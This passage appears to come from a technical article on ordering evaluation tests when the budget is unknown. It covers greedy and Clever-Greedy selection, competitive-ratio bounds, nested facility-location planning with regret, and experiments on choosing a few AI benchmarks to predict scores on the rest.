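Clever-Greedy first compares the values per test, which are 5/1, 9/2 and 12/3 for the first three sizes. The largest is 5/1, so the first phase is A alone. For the second phase, the gains per test are (9 − 5)/2 = 2 for a target of two tests, (12 − 5)/3 ≈ 2.33 for three and (12 − 5)/4 = 1.75 for four. The target is therefore the best set of three, B, C and D. D goes first because it adds three behaviours to A's five. B and C then add two each, and E comes last and adds nothing.

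| Behaviours covered | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set for that budget | 5 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Greedy: A, E, D, B, C | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Clever-Greedy: A, D, B, C, E | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Both orders have a competitive ratio of 12/10 = 1.2, set at a budget of three. No order has a lower ratio on this pool. An order that starts with any test other than A covers four behaviours instead of five at a budget of one, a ratio of 1.25, and any three tests that include A cover at most ten. The second order covers one fewer behaviour than the first at a budget of two, but it covers everything with four tests instead of five.

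### When a long phase is worthwhile

The proof for the greedy method guarantees only that each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the value of the best set of k tests. When k is ten, this guarantees at least 41% of the best set's value after five picks and 65% after ten. An evaluator who instead ran the ten tests in that best set, always choosing the one that added most, would have at least 50% of its value after five tests and 100% after ten.

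The disadvantage of long phases comes at smaller budgets. The best five tests might be worth nearly as much as the best ten, in which case an evaluator halfway through the ten could have little more than half the value available from five tests. Long phases are safe when the best value grows almost in proportion to the budget, because the best five tests are then worth only about half as much as the best ten. When its growth slows quickly and is far from proportional, Bienkowski and colleagues can use the fact that greedy selection does better than its general guarantee. Clever-Greedy adjusts the length of each phase to how the best value grows with the budget, whereas earlier methods of this kind fixed a minimum rate of growth in advance.

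The proof that the ratio never exceeds 1.373 uses a lower bound on the order's value and an upper bound on the best value. Let δ be the highest rate found in step 2, and k the size that achieves it. After i tests of that phase, the order is worth at least OPT(k′) + iδ, because diminishing returns ensure that the first i tests deliver at least their proportional share of the phase's gain. In the example, the lower bounds after each test of the second phase are 7.3, 9.7 and 12 behaviours, and the order covers 8, 10 and 12. The best set of any other size m is worth at most OPT(k) + (m − k)δ, because otherwise size m would have offered a higher rate and been chosen instead of k.

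The remaining task is to control the delay. In the example, the order needs four tests to match the best three, a ratio of 4/3. Bienkowski and colleagues show that this ratio can be large only when the best value is growing slowly, and then the delay loses little value. The first phase has no delay, so Clever-Greedy is optimal at every budget through the end of that phase.

The analysis can hardly be improved without a different method. A computer search by the same team found a pool on which Clever-Greedy's ratio is 1.3724. The pool contains 739,079 tests and has four groups, each locally attractive but less efficient than the next. An evaluator is unlikely to encounter a pool like this.

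Step 1 is difficult in practice because it requires the best set for every budget. With 20 candidate tests there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can score if the score is a simple count, but each further candidate doubles the number. Bienkowski and colleagues suggest using approximate best sets when the exact ones can't be computed, though their guarantee assumes exact ones. The approximate sets must not come from greedy selection, because greedy sets are nested and Clever-Greedy would return the greedy order unchanged. A method that swaps tests after choosing them could find sets that greedy selection misses.

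### A grid where every order loses a fifth

The lower bound of 1.25 comes from a pool of only seven tests. The 20 behaviours they cover can be arranged in a grid with five rows and four columns. Five of the tests each cover one row, which is four behaviours. The other two each cover one column, which is five.

The best pair is the two column tests, which cover ten behaviours. Any other pair covers at most eight, because two rows cover eight, and so do a row and a column, which share one behaviour. An order that doesn't begin with both columns therefore has a ratio of at least 10/8 = 1.25. If an order does begin with both columns, each later row test adds only two behaviours, because the columns already cover the other two in that row. After five tests, this order has covered 16 behaviours, while the five row tests cover all 20, which again gives a ratio of 20/16 = 1.25.

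| Behaviours covered | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 5 tests | 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set for that budget | 5 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Both columns, then rows | 5 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| One column, then rows | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Rows only | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

The grid resembles a common choice in evaluation. Each column could be a test that tries one kind of attack in all five languages, and each row a test that tries all four kinds of attack in one language. If attack tests are available for only two of the four kinds, but language tests are available for all five languages, the attack tests are better for a small budget and the language tests for a larger one.

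Greedy selection runs both columns first, so its ratio is exactly 1.25, the best possible here. Clever-Greedy would take a great deal of computing time without improving the worst case, although with one way of breaking ties it would produce the order with one column, which covers everything one test sooner.

### When the aim is to close the worst gap

The comparison between commitment and computation has a different result if the evaluator wants every item in the pool to be near a chosen test. The evaluator then minimizes the distance from the worst-represented item to its nearest chosen test, which researchers call the k-center problem. The ratio compares the order's worst distance with the smallest worst distance possible.

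Gonzalez's 1985 method starts with any test and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest chosen test. At every budget, the largest distance from any test to its nearest chosen test is at most twice the smallest possible. To see why, suppose that after k picks some test is still a distance r from its nearest chosen test. That test and the k chosen tests are k + 1 points at least r apart, since otherwise the method would have picked the distant test earlier. For any other choice of k tests, two of these points must share the same nearest chosen test, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it.

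In *The price of incrementality in k-center clustering*, Kozma (2026) proved that no order can guarantee a factor below 2, even with unlimited computing time. His simplest example has five items on a line, at about 0, 0.62, 1.62, 2.62 and 3.24. The best single choice is the midpoint, which is at most 1.62 from any item. The best pair is the midpoint's two neighbours, which leave every item within 1 of a chosen one. An order that starts at the midpoint still has a worst distance of 1.62 at a budget of two, while an order that starts anywhere else has a worst distance of at least 2.62 at a budget of one. Every order therefore has a worst distance at least about 1.62 times the best possible at one of these two budgets.

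Raising the factor further requires conflicts among more than two budgets. With items at 0, 0.5, 0.78, 0.9 and 1, the best single choice is 0.5, the best pair is 0 and 0.78, and the best three are 0, 0.5 and 0.9. An order that starts with 0.78 and then adds 0 is acceptable with one item and optimal with two, but it can't produce the best three, which exclude 0.78. Every order of these items is worse than the best choice by a factor of about 1.8 at some budget. Longer lines with shrinking intervals bring the factor arbitrarily close to 2. ChatGPT found both constructions from a single prompt, after Kozma had spent some time on the problem.

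It was already known that, unless P = NP, no method can guarantee better than a factor of 2 in reasonable time, even for a single known budget. Committing to one order imposes the same limit for this aim, and a quick method already achieves it. For coverage, however, an evaluator with enough computing time can raise the guarantee from 63% to 73%.

### Scores without diminishing returns

Some scores lack diminishing returns but still do not depend on completing a particular combination of tests. Accountable scores, introduced earlier, are one example. The evaluator can order any set of n tests so that, for every i, the first i tests have at least i/n of the set's value.

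Greedy selection can fail badly here. Suppose a team writes tests one at a time, each takes the same effort to write, and the finished suite must run within 100 minutes. A collection is worth as much as its most valuable subset that fits within that limit. One long test takes 99 minutes and is worth 99. Ten short tests take 2 minutes and are worth 98 each, and ten trivial tests take 0.1 minutes and are worth 0.1 each. Greedy selection picks the long test first. No short test fits beside it, so adding one would not raise the collection's value, and every later pick is a trivial test. After ten picks the collection is worth 99.9, whereas the ten short tests would be worth 980. The ratio can be made arbitrarily large by having the long test fill even more of the limit and making the short tests shorter and more numerous.

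*General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* avoids this with phases that grow at a fixed rate. The evaluator runs the best single test, then the best sets of 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on. Each size is the previous one multiplied by about 2.618 (one plus the golden ratio) and rounded up. Within each phase, the tests follow the order that accountability makes possible. This schedule has a competitive ratio of at most 2.618.

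Budgets of seven and eight show why. The best average value per test never rises with the budget, because an accountable set can always lose one test without lowering its average. At a budget of seven, the evaluator has finished the best three tests, and the best seven have at most 7/3 of their value. At a budget of eight, the evaluator has run one test, then three, then four of the best eight, and the best eight have at most twice the value of those four. In later phases both ratios get closer to 2.618 but never exceed it. The method needs the best set for each size on its schedule. If the evaluator can find only sets with half the best value, the bound doubles to 5.236.

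In *Incremental Maximization via Continuization*, Disser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio below 2.246 for accountable scores, and they conjecture that the true limit is 2.618. They prove the bound by reducing every accountable score to a simple kind, in which the tests fall into separate groups and only the most valuable group counts. An evaluator would face such a score if the final report could include results from only one group. Work on one group would then be wasted once another group became more valuable.

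Choosing the order partly at random improves the guarantee to 1.772 for accountable scores, and no random method can guarantee better than 1.447. These figures describe the average value over many random draws at a given budget. A team that runs one evaluation draws only one order, which may do worse.

A score is *subadditive* if the value of a combined set never exceeds the sum of its parts' values, so that f(A ∪ B) ≤ f(A) + f(B). Disser and Weckbecker's *Incremental Maximization for a Broad Class of Objectives* gives an example that is subadditive but not accountable. In it, the value of a collection of identical square tiles is the side length of the largest square they can fill. Four tiles make a square of side 2, but three make only a square of side 1. Removing any of the four tiles therefore lowers the value by 1, which is more than the average value per tile of 0.5. An evaluation that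 needs a complete grid of conditions, such as every language paired with every topic, could behave similarly.

Subadditive scores still have a weaker form of accountability, because when a set is split in two, at least one part has at least half the value. By halving repeatedly, Disser and Weckbecker show that a set of n tests can be ordered so that the first i tests have at least i/(2n) of its value. Their method again runs best sets in phases, with each set at least 3.414 times the size of the last, and chooses the sizes that give the most value per test. It guarantees a ratio of 2 + √2, or about 3.414, which was the first finite guarantee for subadditive scores.

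| Type of score | Method | Guaranteed ratio | Guaranteed share of best value | Limit for any single order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | Greedy selection | 1.582 | 63% | 1.25 |
| Submodular | Clever-Greedy | 1.373 | 73% | 1.25 |
| Accountable | Phases of 1, 3, 8, 21, … | 2.618 | 38% | 2.246 |
| Subadditive | Phases at least 3.414 times larger each time | 3.414 | 29% | 2.246 |

Tests that are useful only in combination, such as the matched job applications, fall outside all these classes, and no finite ratio is possible for them in general.

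### Using the ratios in practice

A competitive ratio is a lower bound that holds for every pool and every budget. It is useful to an evaluator who cannot study the pool closely, because checking the type of score is enough to rule out a very large loss. But it is a poor forecast of the loss on a particular pool. In Church and ReVelle's covering problems, for example, greedy selection never fell below 90% of the best value, although its guarantee is only 63%.

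The evaluator can often calculate a better floor for the pool at hand. By the second step of the greedy proof, the best k tests cannot be worth more than the value of the tests already chosen plus the k largest gains now available:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(k) \;\leq\; f(S) + \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest gains over } S$$

In the example with twelve behaviours, A and E cover nine, and each remaining test would add one. The best three tests therefore cover at most 9 + 3 = 12. The greedy set of three covers ten, so the evaluator knows it achieves at least 83% of the best value without having to search for the best set. The general guarantee for three tests is 70%.

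Another way to improve the guarantee is to measure how much the tests overlap. Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental-Decremental Maximization*, describe a bound due to Conforti and Cornuéjols that depends on the score's *curvature*, c. For a submodular score, c is the largest share of its stand-alone value that any test loses when the evaluator has already run everything else. Greedy selection then has a ratio of at most

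$$c \cdot \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} - 1}$$

When the tests don't overlap, c is 0 and the ratio approaches 1. If no test loses more than a fifth of its value to overlap, the ratio is at most 1.10, and if none loses more than half, it is at most 1.27. A single redundant test raises c to 1 and restores the general bound of 1.582. Large pools of benchmarks usually contain near-duplicates, so the formula will rarely help there. The evaluator can't simply delete every redundant test first, because in the example that would remove A, which is the best single test even though B, C and D make it redundant.

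The same paper mentions a class of submodular scores for which some order is best at every budget. Economists call these scores *gross substitutes*. If the prices of some tests rise, a buyer who chooses the most worthwhile bundle will still want any test they had already chosen whose price stayed the same. The class includes sums of separate test values and scores for dividing interchangeable trials among separate categories, but it does not in general include scores for coverage by overlapping tests.

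The 63% guarantee requires a submodular score. Besides the facility location objective, Smola considers the share of variation in all benchmark results that the chosen benchmarks explain. This score is not submodular, because a benchmark that explains little alone can explain more alongside another, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. However, Smola shows that the facility location score, computed with squared correlations, never exceeds the share of variation explained. The facility location score of the chosen benchmarks is therefore a minimum for the share they explain, though an order built for facility location may be further from the best possible share.

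The guarantees above also assume that all tests cost the same. For tests whose costs differ but whose values add up, Disser and Weckbecker report that an evaluator who can skip any test that does not fit the budget can always reach half of the best value, and that no order guarantees more. If the evaluator cannot skip tests, and the most valuable test is worth M times the least valuable, no order can guarantee more than 1/M of the best value.

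A competitive ratio describes an order only at its worst budget. The greedy and Clever-Greedy orders for the twelve behaviours both have a ratio of 1.2, but the greedy order is better at a budget of two and the Clever-Greedy order is better at four. An evaluator who may have to stop after two tests should prefer the greedy order, and one who expects to run at least four should prefer the Clever-Greedy order.

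## Planning for a known range of budgets

A competitive ratio covers every possible budget, including ones no one would set. Most teams know more about their funding than this assumes. A team that can run 50 tests now and perhaps 50 more later needs only a set of 50 and a set of 100 that contains it. The order of tests within each stage doesn't matter, and neither does the value of the first 30 tests or the first 80.

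### When to plan for the later budget

Suppose a team can pay for one test now and, with probability q, for a second one later. The tests are A, B and C from the example with six behaviours, where A reaches four alone and five with a partner, while B reaches three alone and six with C. The expected coverage is

$$\text{A first: } 4(1-q) + 5q = 4 + q \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } 3(1-q) + 6q = 3 + 3q$$

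Starting with A and starting with B reach the same average number of behaviours at q = 1/2, so the team should start with B if the second test is more likely than not. The competitive ratio does not depend on q. It is 1.2 for A and 1.33 for B, which favours A even when the second test is nearly certain. But at q = 0.9, starting with A reaches 4.9 behaviours on average and starting with B reaches 5.7.

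The *regret* of a set is the amount by which it falls short of the best set for the budget that the team actually had. Starting with A has a regret of one behaviour if the money for a second test arrives, and none otherwise. Starting with B has a regret of one behaviour if the money does not arrive. In general, let L₁ be the loss at the smaller budget from planning for the larger one, and L₂ the loss at the larger budget from planning for the smaller one. Planning for the larger budget has the lower expected regret when

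$$q > \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

The team only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its precise value. If planning ahead would lose one behaviour now and failing to plan ahead would lose four later, any probability above 20% justifies planning ahead.

Expected regret also measures how much it is worth to find out the later budget before choosing the first test, because a team that knew the budget would start with the right test and have no regret. At q = 1/2, either choice has an expected regret of half a behaviour, so that is what an answer from the funder is worth. At q = 0.95, the answer is worth only 0.05 of a behaviour. It makes sense to ask first, especially when the answer could go either way and the two plans differ a lot.

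The threshold changes if the team measures regret as a percentage, because a lost behaviour is a larger share of a small total. Starting with A then loses 17% at a budget of two, and starting with B loses 25% at a budget of one, so B has the lower expected regret only when q is above 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that only the final results matter. If the team makes a decision after the first stage, the first test's coverage counts even when a second test follows. If the second test is certain to run and both stages' results matter equally, starting with A gives 4 + 5 = 9 and starting with B gives 3 + 6 = 9, so B no longer has an advantage. The weight on each budget should reflect how likely testing is to stop there and how much people will rely on the results at that point.

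### Fixing the first stage or the whole sequence

Facility planners face the same uncertainty when they must open some sites now without knowing how many they will eventually have. Current, Ratick and ReVelle (1998), in *Dynamic Facility Location When the Total Number of Facilities is Uncertain*, proposed choosing the initial sites either to minimise expected regret, which requires a probability for each possible final number, or to minimise the largest regret, which requires only a list of the possible numbers. Berman and Drezner (2008), in *The p-median problem under uncertainty*, assumed known probabilities and chose the initial sites that minimise the expected future distance.

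These models commit the planner only to the initial sites. Every later set must contain them, but the best later set of four need not contain the best later set of three. McGarvey and Thorsen used the approach of Current and colleagues to solve one problem for final totals of one to four sites. The solutions used six different sites in all, and the set of four shared only one site with the set of three. McGarvey and Thorsen's own model requires each set to contain all the smaller ones, so its solutions used four sites in all.

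The right choice depends on whether the remaining money comes in one payment or several. If there will be one further payment of unknown size, the team will learn its size before choosing any more tests, so the possible later sets are alternatives and need not contain one another. The approach of Current and colleagues fits this case, and its expected regret is never higher than that of a nested plan, because it has fewer constraints. If the money may come in several instalments, the team will have run the third test before it knows whether there will be a fourth, so it needs a nested plan.

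McGarvey and Thorsen's model is a nested version of the p-median problem. Let h number the possible budgets from smallest to largest, let p_h be the number of sites that budget h allows, and let d_ij be the distance from customer i to site j. The variable x_jh is 1 if site j is open at budget h and 0 otherwise. The variable y_ijh is 1 if customer i uses site j at budget h. The total distance at budget h is then

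$$z_h = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, y_{ijh}$$

and a plan must satisfy four conditions:

$$\sum_j x_{jh} = p_h, \qquad \sum_j y_{ijh} = 1, \qquad y_{ijh} \leq x_{jh}, \qquad x_{jh} \geq x_{j,h-1}$$

For each budget, the planner opens exactly as many sites as the budget allows and assigns each customer to one open site. The nesting constraint requires a site that is open at one budget to stay open at every larger one. Without it, the problem would split into a separate p-median problem for each budget. *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for nested p-center problems* (Brandstetter and Sinnl, 2024) traces constraints of this kind to a 1975 paper by Roodman and Schwarz about closing facilities one after another.

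McGarvey and Thorsen consider two aims. Let α_h be the smallest possible total distance at budget h when the planner can ignore all other budgets.

$$\text{Least expected regret: } \min \sum_h z_h \qquad\qquad \text{Least maximum regret: } \min\, \max_h \frac{z_h - \alpha_h}{\alpha_h}$$

Because α_h is the same for every plan, the formula for expected regret can leave it out, and the plan with the smallest expected distance also has the smallest expected regret. McGarvey and Thorsen treat all budgets as equally likely. If some budgets are likelier or matter more than others, the planner multiplies each z_h by the probability or weight of that budget.

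Maximum regret is a percentage relative to α_h, so the planner must first find α_h by solving the problem separately for each budget. Adding 1 to the maximum regret gives the competitive ratio, restricted to the budgets on the list. Maximum regret needs no probabilities, but a single unlikely budget can determine the whole plan.

If similarities replace distances, z_h becomes the facility location objective, which the evaluator maximises, and y_ijh shows which chosen test represents item i.

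### What planning for several budgets saves

McGarvey and Thorsen compared nested plans with single-budget plans on 30 published test problems, each with 20 candidate sites and 80 customers. The planner might open one to four sites. To make each single-budget plan, they found the best set for one of these numbers, then added or removed sites as well as possible to reach the others. This comparison favors single-budget planning because it assumes that a planner who guessed the wrong number would adjust the plan this well.

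| Plan | Highest average regret at any budget | Highest regret reported for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best one, then add | 6.4% (four sites) | 19.0% (four sites) |
| Best two, then add or remove | 7.3% (one site) | 20.6% (one site) |
| Best three, then add or remove | 9.9% (one site) | 21.6% (one site) |
| Best four, then remove | 11.3% (one site) | 28.0% (one site) |
| Nested, least expected regret | 3.9% (four sites) | 10.1% (one site) |
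| Nested, least maximum regret | 3.5% (three sites) | 9.6% (three sites) |

Either nested plan roughly halves the worst loss. The two plans differ little, so in these problems considering all four budgets mattered much more than choosing the right kind of regret. Greedy selection also starts with the best single site, so apart from ties, its total distance over the four budgets can't be lower than that of the plan in the table's top row.

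Some of the loss is unavoidable. In the problem where the plan with the least maximum regret has a maximum loss of 9.6%, every building order loses at least that much at one of the four budgets.

The table below gives the details for one of the 30 problems, number 27, when the planner starts from the best pair.

| | 1 site | 2 sites | 3 sites | 4 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 218,369 | 155,883 | 125,693 | 105,416 |
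| Total distance of the plan based on the best pair | 235,518 | 155,883 | 126,314 | 110,166 |
| Extra distance | 17,149 | 0 | 621 | 4,750 |
| Regret | 7.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

About three quarters of the extra distance comes from the budget of one. If a planner could rule out that budget, the same plan's maximum regret would fall from 7.9% to 4.5%.

Brandstetter and Sinnl applied the nesting constraint to the k-center problem, which concerns the worst distance rather than the total. They used two collections of standard test problems, with three consecutive budgets for each. Nesting increased the sum of the three worst distances by less than 2.5% in one collection and less than 15% in the other. When they minimised the maximum regret instead, it was at most about 5% in the first collection but reached 39% in the second. Kozma's proof, described earlier, allows losses of almost 100% for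 this aim.

In the first collection, the maximum regret was zero in every problem with at least 30 sites. This is encouraging for larger test suites, but the budgets in each problem differed by only one or two sites. An evaluator who expects to double the number of tests can't rely on this result.

Their study also shows how many sites a planner would use by choosing afresh for each budget. In one problem, the best separate sets of four, five and six sites had worst distances of 22, 19 and 17, a total of 58, and used twelve different sites between them. The nested plan used six sites and had a total of 61, about 5% more. Other equally good separate sets might have shared more sites.

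### Why guarantees are weaker for total distance

These measured losses are far below the theoretical worst cases. Mettu and Plaxton (1999), in *The Online Median Problem*, studied how well a planner can minimise total distance by opening sites one at a time without knowing the final number. They showed that greedy selection has no finite competitive ratio for this problem.

A small version of their example has ten customers, each two units from every other, and a hub one unit from all of them. The planner can open a site at the hub or at any customer. Greedy selection starts with the hub, because the total distance is then 10, compared with 18 for a site at any one customer. With ten sites, the best choice is one at every customer, which reduces the total to zero. Greedy selection has already used one site on the hub, so one customer must still travel one unit, and the ratio of its total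 distance to the best possible total is infinite.

The result looks very different if the planner measures similarity, defined here as 2 minus distance. Starting with the hub then gives the best possible score at every budget up to nine, and 19 out of 20 at a budget of ten, where the absolute regret is still one unit. The ratios differ because a ratio of distances divides by the distance that remains under the best set, which can fall to zero as the budget grows, while the similarity that the best set achieves never falls.

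This matters to an evaluator who cares about the behaviours that no test reaches. If the best set covers all 100 behaviours and the chosen set misses one, the relative regret is 1% when measured by coverage but infinite when measured by missed behaviours. Absolute regret avoids this problem because it is one behaviour by either measure.

Mettu and Plaxton found a more careful method with a ratio just under 40. It first chooses a promising region and then repeatedly narrows it down to a single site. Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues, in *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding*, reduced the ratio to 8, assuming unlimited computing time, and Lin, Nagarajan, Rajaraman and Williamson independently reached the same figure. The method of Chrobak and colleagues plans backwards from the largest budget:

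1. Find the best set for every budget. For each power of two, list the smallest budget whose best total distance is no more than that power.
2. Start with the best set for the largest budget on the list.
3. For the next smaller budget on the list, take its best set and replace each site with the nearest site in the larger set already chosen. Repeat down to the smallest budget.
4. At a budget between two on the list, use the set for the smaller one.

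The replacement in step 3 adds a limited distance. Suppose a customer is a distance a from its site in the smaller best set and b from its site in the larger chosen set. Those two sites are at most a + b apart, so the replacement is at most a + b from the original site and 2a + b from the customer. Summed over all customers and replacements, the total distance is at most twice the sum of the best totals for that budget and the larger ones on the list. These totals are below successive powers of two, so their sum is less than twice the largest power. That power is less than twice the best total for the budget in use, so the total distance is less than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times that best total.

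The argument depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distances calculated from test similarities may not obey this rule, in which case the guarantee is weaker.

Chrobak and Hurand, in *Better Bounds for Incremental Medians*, lowered the ratio to about 7.656 by choosing two smaller sets at a time. They also proved that no method can guarantee a ratio below 2.01. They found an order with a ratio of 2 for the special case in which, for each budget, all customers are equally far from their nearest site in the best set.

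| Aim | Proven guarantee with unlimited computing time | No order can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coverage | 1.373 | 1.25 |
| Smallest worst distance | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest total distance | 7.656 | 2.01 |

### When only two budgets are possible

The guarantee improves considerably if the planner knows that the final number will be either k or some larger number l. For total distance, Chrobak and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio is exactly 2 − 1/l. The planner compares two plans and takes the one with the lower ratio:

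- Open the best k sites now. If more money arrives, add the l − k sites from the best set of l that help most.
- Find the best set of l sites and open the k of them that work best alone. If more money arrives, open the rest.

An example with two customers shows that neither plan can always avoid a loss. Each customer has a private site half a unit away, and they share a site one unit from both. The shared site is the best single site, with a total distance of 2, and the private sites are the best pair, with a total of 1. A planner who starts with the shared site has a total of 1.5 instead of 1 when the budget is two. A planner who starts with a private site has a total of 3 instead of 2 when the budget is one, because the other customer must travel 2.5 units. In both cases, the ratio of the planner's total to the best total is 1.5, which equals 2 − 1/2.

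The same two plans give a stronger guarantee for coverage, or any other submodular score that never falls when tests are added. Suppose the budget may double from 50 tests to 100, and let r be the value of the best 50 tests divided by the value of the best 100. Because returns diminish, r is at least one half.

Here r is the best value for 50 tests divided by the best value for 100. If the evaluator runs the best 50 first, adding the best 50 from the optimal set of 100 closes at least half of the gap to that set's value. The final set therefore has at least (1 + r)/2 of the best value for 100 tests. If the evaluator instead starts with the most valuable 50 of the best 100, those 50 have at least half the value of all 100, which is 1/(2r) of the best value for 50 tests. The first plan has the stronger guarantee when r is above about 0.618, and the second when r is below it. Both guarantees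 are 81% at that threshold, which is the worst case, so the better plan reaches at least 81% of the best value at both budgets, compared with 73% for Clever-Greedy at every budget.

For total distance with the same two budgets, the best guarantee is a ratio of 1.99, which allows almost twice the smallest possible distance.

### A planning procedure

An evaluator can combine these methods as follows.

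1. List the budgets at which testing might stop or someone might use the results. Ask the funder about the later ones before choosing the first tests.
2. Give each budget a weight for its probability and for how much depends on the results at that point.
3. Find the best set for each budget separately, or a good approximation, and record its value.
4. Build several nested plans. These should include the best small set with additions, the best part of the best large set, and a solution of the nested model if the pool is small enough.
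5. Calculate the regret of each plan at every listed budget, and the weighted average. See whether the preferred plan changes when the weights do.

Step 3 is often feasible even for large pools. *An efficient Benders decomposition for the p-median problem* (2021) tests an exact method for single budgets on problems with up to 115,475 sites. Nested problems are harder. McGarvey and Thorsen used a commercial solver to find the plan with the least expected regret for every problem with 400 sites, in about seven minutes on average. For problems with 700 or more sites, the solver did not finish within its ten-minute limit. *A Benders decomposition approach for hierarchical k-medoids* (2026) gives a more compact exact formulation, which minimises the sum of total distances over all budgets. It needs one distance variable for each item and budget instead of one for each item-site pair.

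McGarvey and Thorsen also developed an approximate method. It temporarily allows plans that break the nesting constraint or the rule that each customer uses one site, but penalises them. This relaxed problem is easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the total distance. To get a nested plan, the method ranks the sites by their contribution at each budget, adds up each site's ranks and opens the sites in that order. After ten minutes, the plans for problems with 400 to 900 sites were on average between 0.4% and 2.6% above the lower bound. Minimising the maximum regret was harder. Even after an hour, the solver could not prove that any of its plans was the best, while the approximate method found plans with a maximum regret of about 10% to 12%.

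If the sets in step 3 are only approximate, the true regret may exceed the calculated regret. For a submodular score, the evaluator can use the upper limit from the previous section, which adds the largest remaining gains to the value already reached.

The twelve-behaviour example from the previous section shows why step 5 matters. Suppose the team may have the budget for one, two or three tests, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%.

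| Behaviours covered | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | Expected coverage | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set for that budget | 5 | 9 | 12 | – | – |
| A, E, D | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8.7 | 17% |
| B, C, D | 4 | 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 20% |

The order B, C, D has the higher expected coverage, but A, E, D has the lower maximum regret. The maximum regret for B, C, D occurs when the budget covers only one test, which is the least likely case. If the funder confirms funding for at least two tests, the maximum regret of B, C, D falls to 11% while that of A, E, D stays at 17%, so B, C, D is better on both measures.

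## How much a fixed order loses on real AI benchmarks

On some pools, even the best order loses a fifth of the achievable coverage at some budget. Smola found much smaller losses on tables of real benchmark scores. With three benchmarks, greedy selection came within 2.3% of the best possible set on average. The only evidence for larger sets and for individual prompts is indirect, but it suggests that evaluators usually lose more from unreliable data than from committing to an order.

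### Predicting many scores from a few

Smola arranged published results in tables, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The four main tables differ widely in size and completeness.

| Table | Models | Benchmarks | Scores available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 | 57 subjects | 100% |
| MTEB | 263 | 56 tasks | 77% |
| MERGED | 118 | 114 | 31% |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 34% |

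MTEB is a benchmark for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can search and compare. MERGED combines nine public leaderboards, and BenchPress compiles scores from papers and developers' documentation.

The aim is to run a new model on a few benchmarks and predict its scores on the rest. A linear regression makes the predictions using only the correlations between benchmarks among earlier models. Smola judged it by R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing each benchmark's average. For each table, he held out a tenth of the models at a time, chose benchmarks using the others, and repeated this for 50 different splits.

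He compared several ways of scoring a set S of benchmarks, and two of them predicted best. Let r_ij be the correlation between benchmarks i and j, and R²(j | S) the share of the variation in benchmark j that a regression on the whole set S explains. Then

$$f_{\text{FL}}(S) = \sum_j \max_{i \in S} \max(r_{ij}, 0) \qquad\qquad f_{\text{EV}}(S) = \sum_j R^2(j \mid S)$$

The first is the facility location objective, with correlations as the similarities. The second, *explained variance*, measures how much of each benchmark's variation the chosen benchmarks explain together, rather than using only its best proxy. Suppose a benchmark's scores are the sum of two unrelated skills that vary equally, and each skill has its own benchmark. Each single-skill benchmark has a correlation of 0.71 with the combined one and explains half of its variation. For the combined benchmark, facility location gives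 0.71 whether the evaluator runs one of the single-skill benchmarks or both, while explained variance gives 0.5 for one and 1 for both.

If the estimated correlations are accurate, explained variance determines how good the predictions will be. Each of the n chosen benchmarks adds 1 for itself, so with N benchmarks in the table

$$R^2 = \frac{f_{\text{EV}}(S) - n}{N - n}$$

This makes it possible to convert a loss in the objective into a loss in prediction accuracy.

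### Greedy orders against the best three benchmarks

For each split of the four main tables, Smola scored every possible set of three benchmarks, which for MMLU means 29,260 sets. He then compared the best set with the first three benchmarks that greedy selection picks. With facility location, the greedy set averaged at least 98.8% of the best value in every table. The lowest figure for a single split was 96.1%, on MERGED. On MMLU, the greedy set's value matched the best to three decimal places in every split. With explained variance, the lowest average was 97.7%, on MTEB.

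These results are far better than the guarantees, which are only 70% for facility location with three benchmarks. Explained variance lacks diminishing returns. In the four tables, 10% to 14% of the possible gains grew after greedy selection added another benchmark. Smola therefore calculated a guarantee from the data for sets of two, and it averaged only 51% to 60%.

The shortfall from 100% is the regret of a fixed order at a budget of three. It reduces prediction accuracy only slightly. The explained variance of MTEB's 56 tasks cannot exceed 56, so a shortfall of 2.3% is at most 1.3. Averaged over the 53 tasks that the evaluator does not run, this is a loss of at most 0.024 in R². The limit is about the same for the other three tables.

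Trying every set quickly becomes impractical as the budget grows, but the facility location scores still limit the loss at a budget of ten, because no set can score more than 1 for each benchmark in the table. After ten picks, the greedy order averaged 97% of that maximum on MMLU and 94% on MTEB, so its average regret is at most about 3% and 6%. On MERGED and BenchPress it averaged 82% and 81%, so its average regret could be as high as about 18% and 19%. It may be smaller, because the best set of ten may also fall well short of the maximum.

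### Why a poor early choice matters less over time

The losses are small partly because many different sets are almost equally good. Smola repeated the selection of five benchmarks using random samples of 80% of the earlier models. Two such selections typically shared about three of their five benchmarks on MTEB, and only about one on MERGED. Yet in both tables, these selections predicted new scores about as well as the original. So even when the best set of five excludes the best single benchmark, another set of five that includes it may do nearly as well.

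A selection rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, always adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst. At the first step none have been chosen, so every candidate ties and the choice is arbitrary. When Yao and colleagues applied this rule to MMLU, the first choice was often poor. With one subject, the average R² was 0.53, compared with 0.86 for facility location. With five subjects, the gap had narrowed to 0.889 compared with 0.918.

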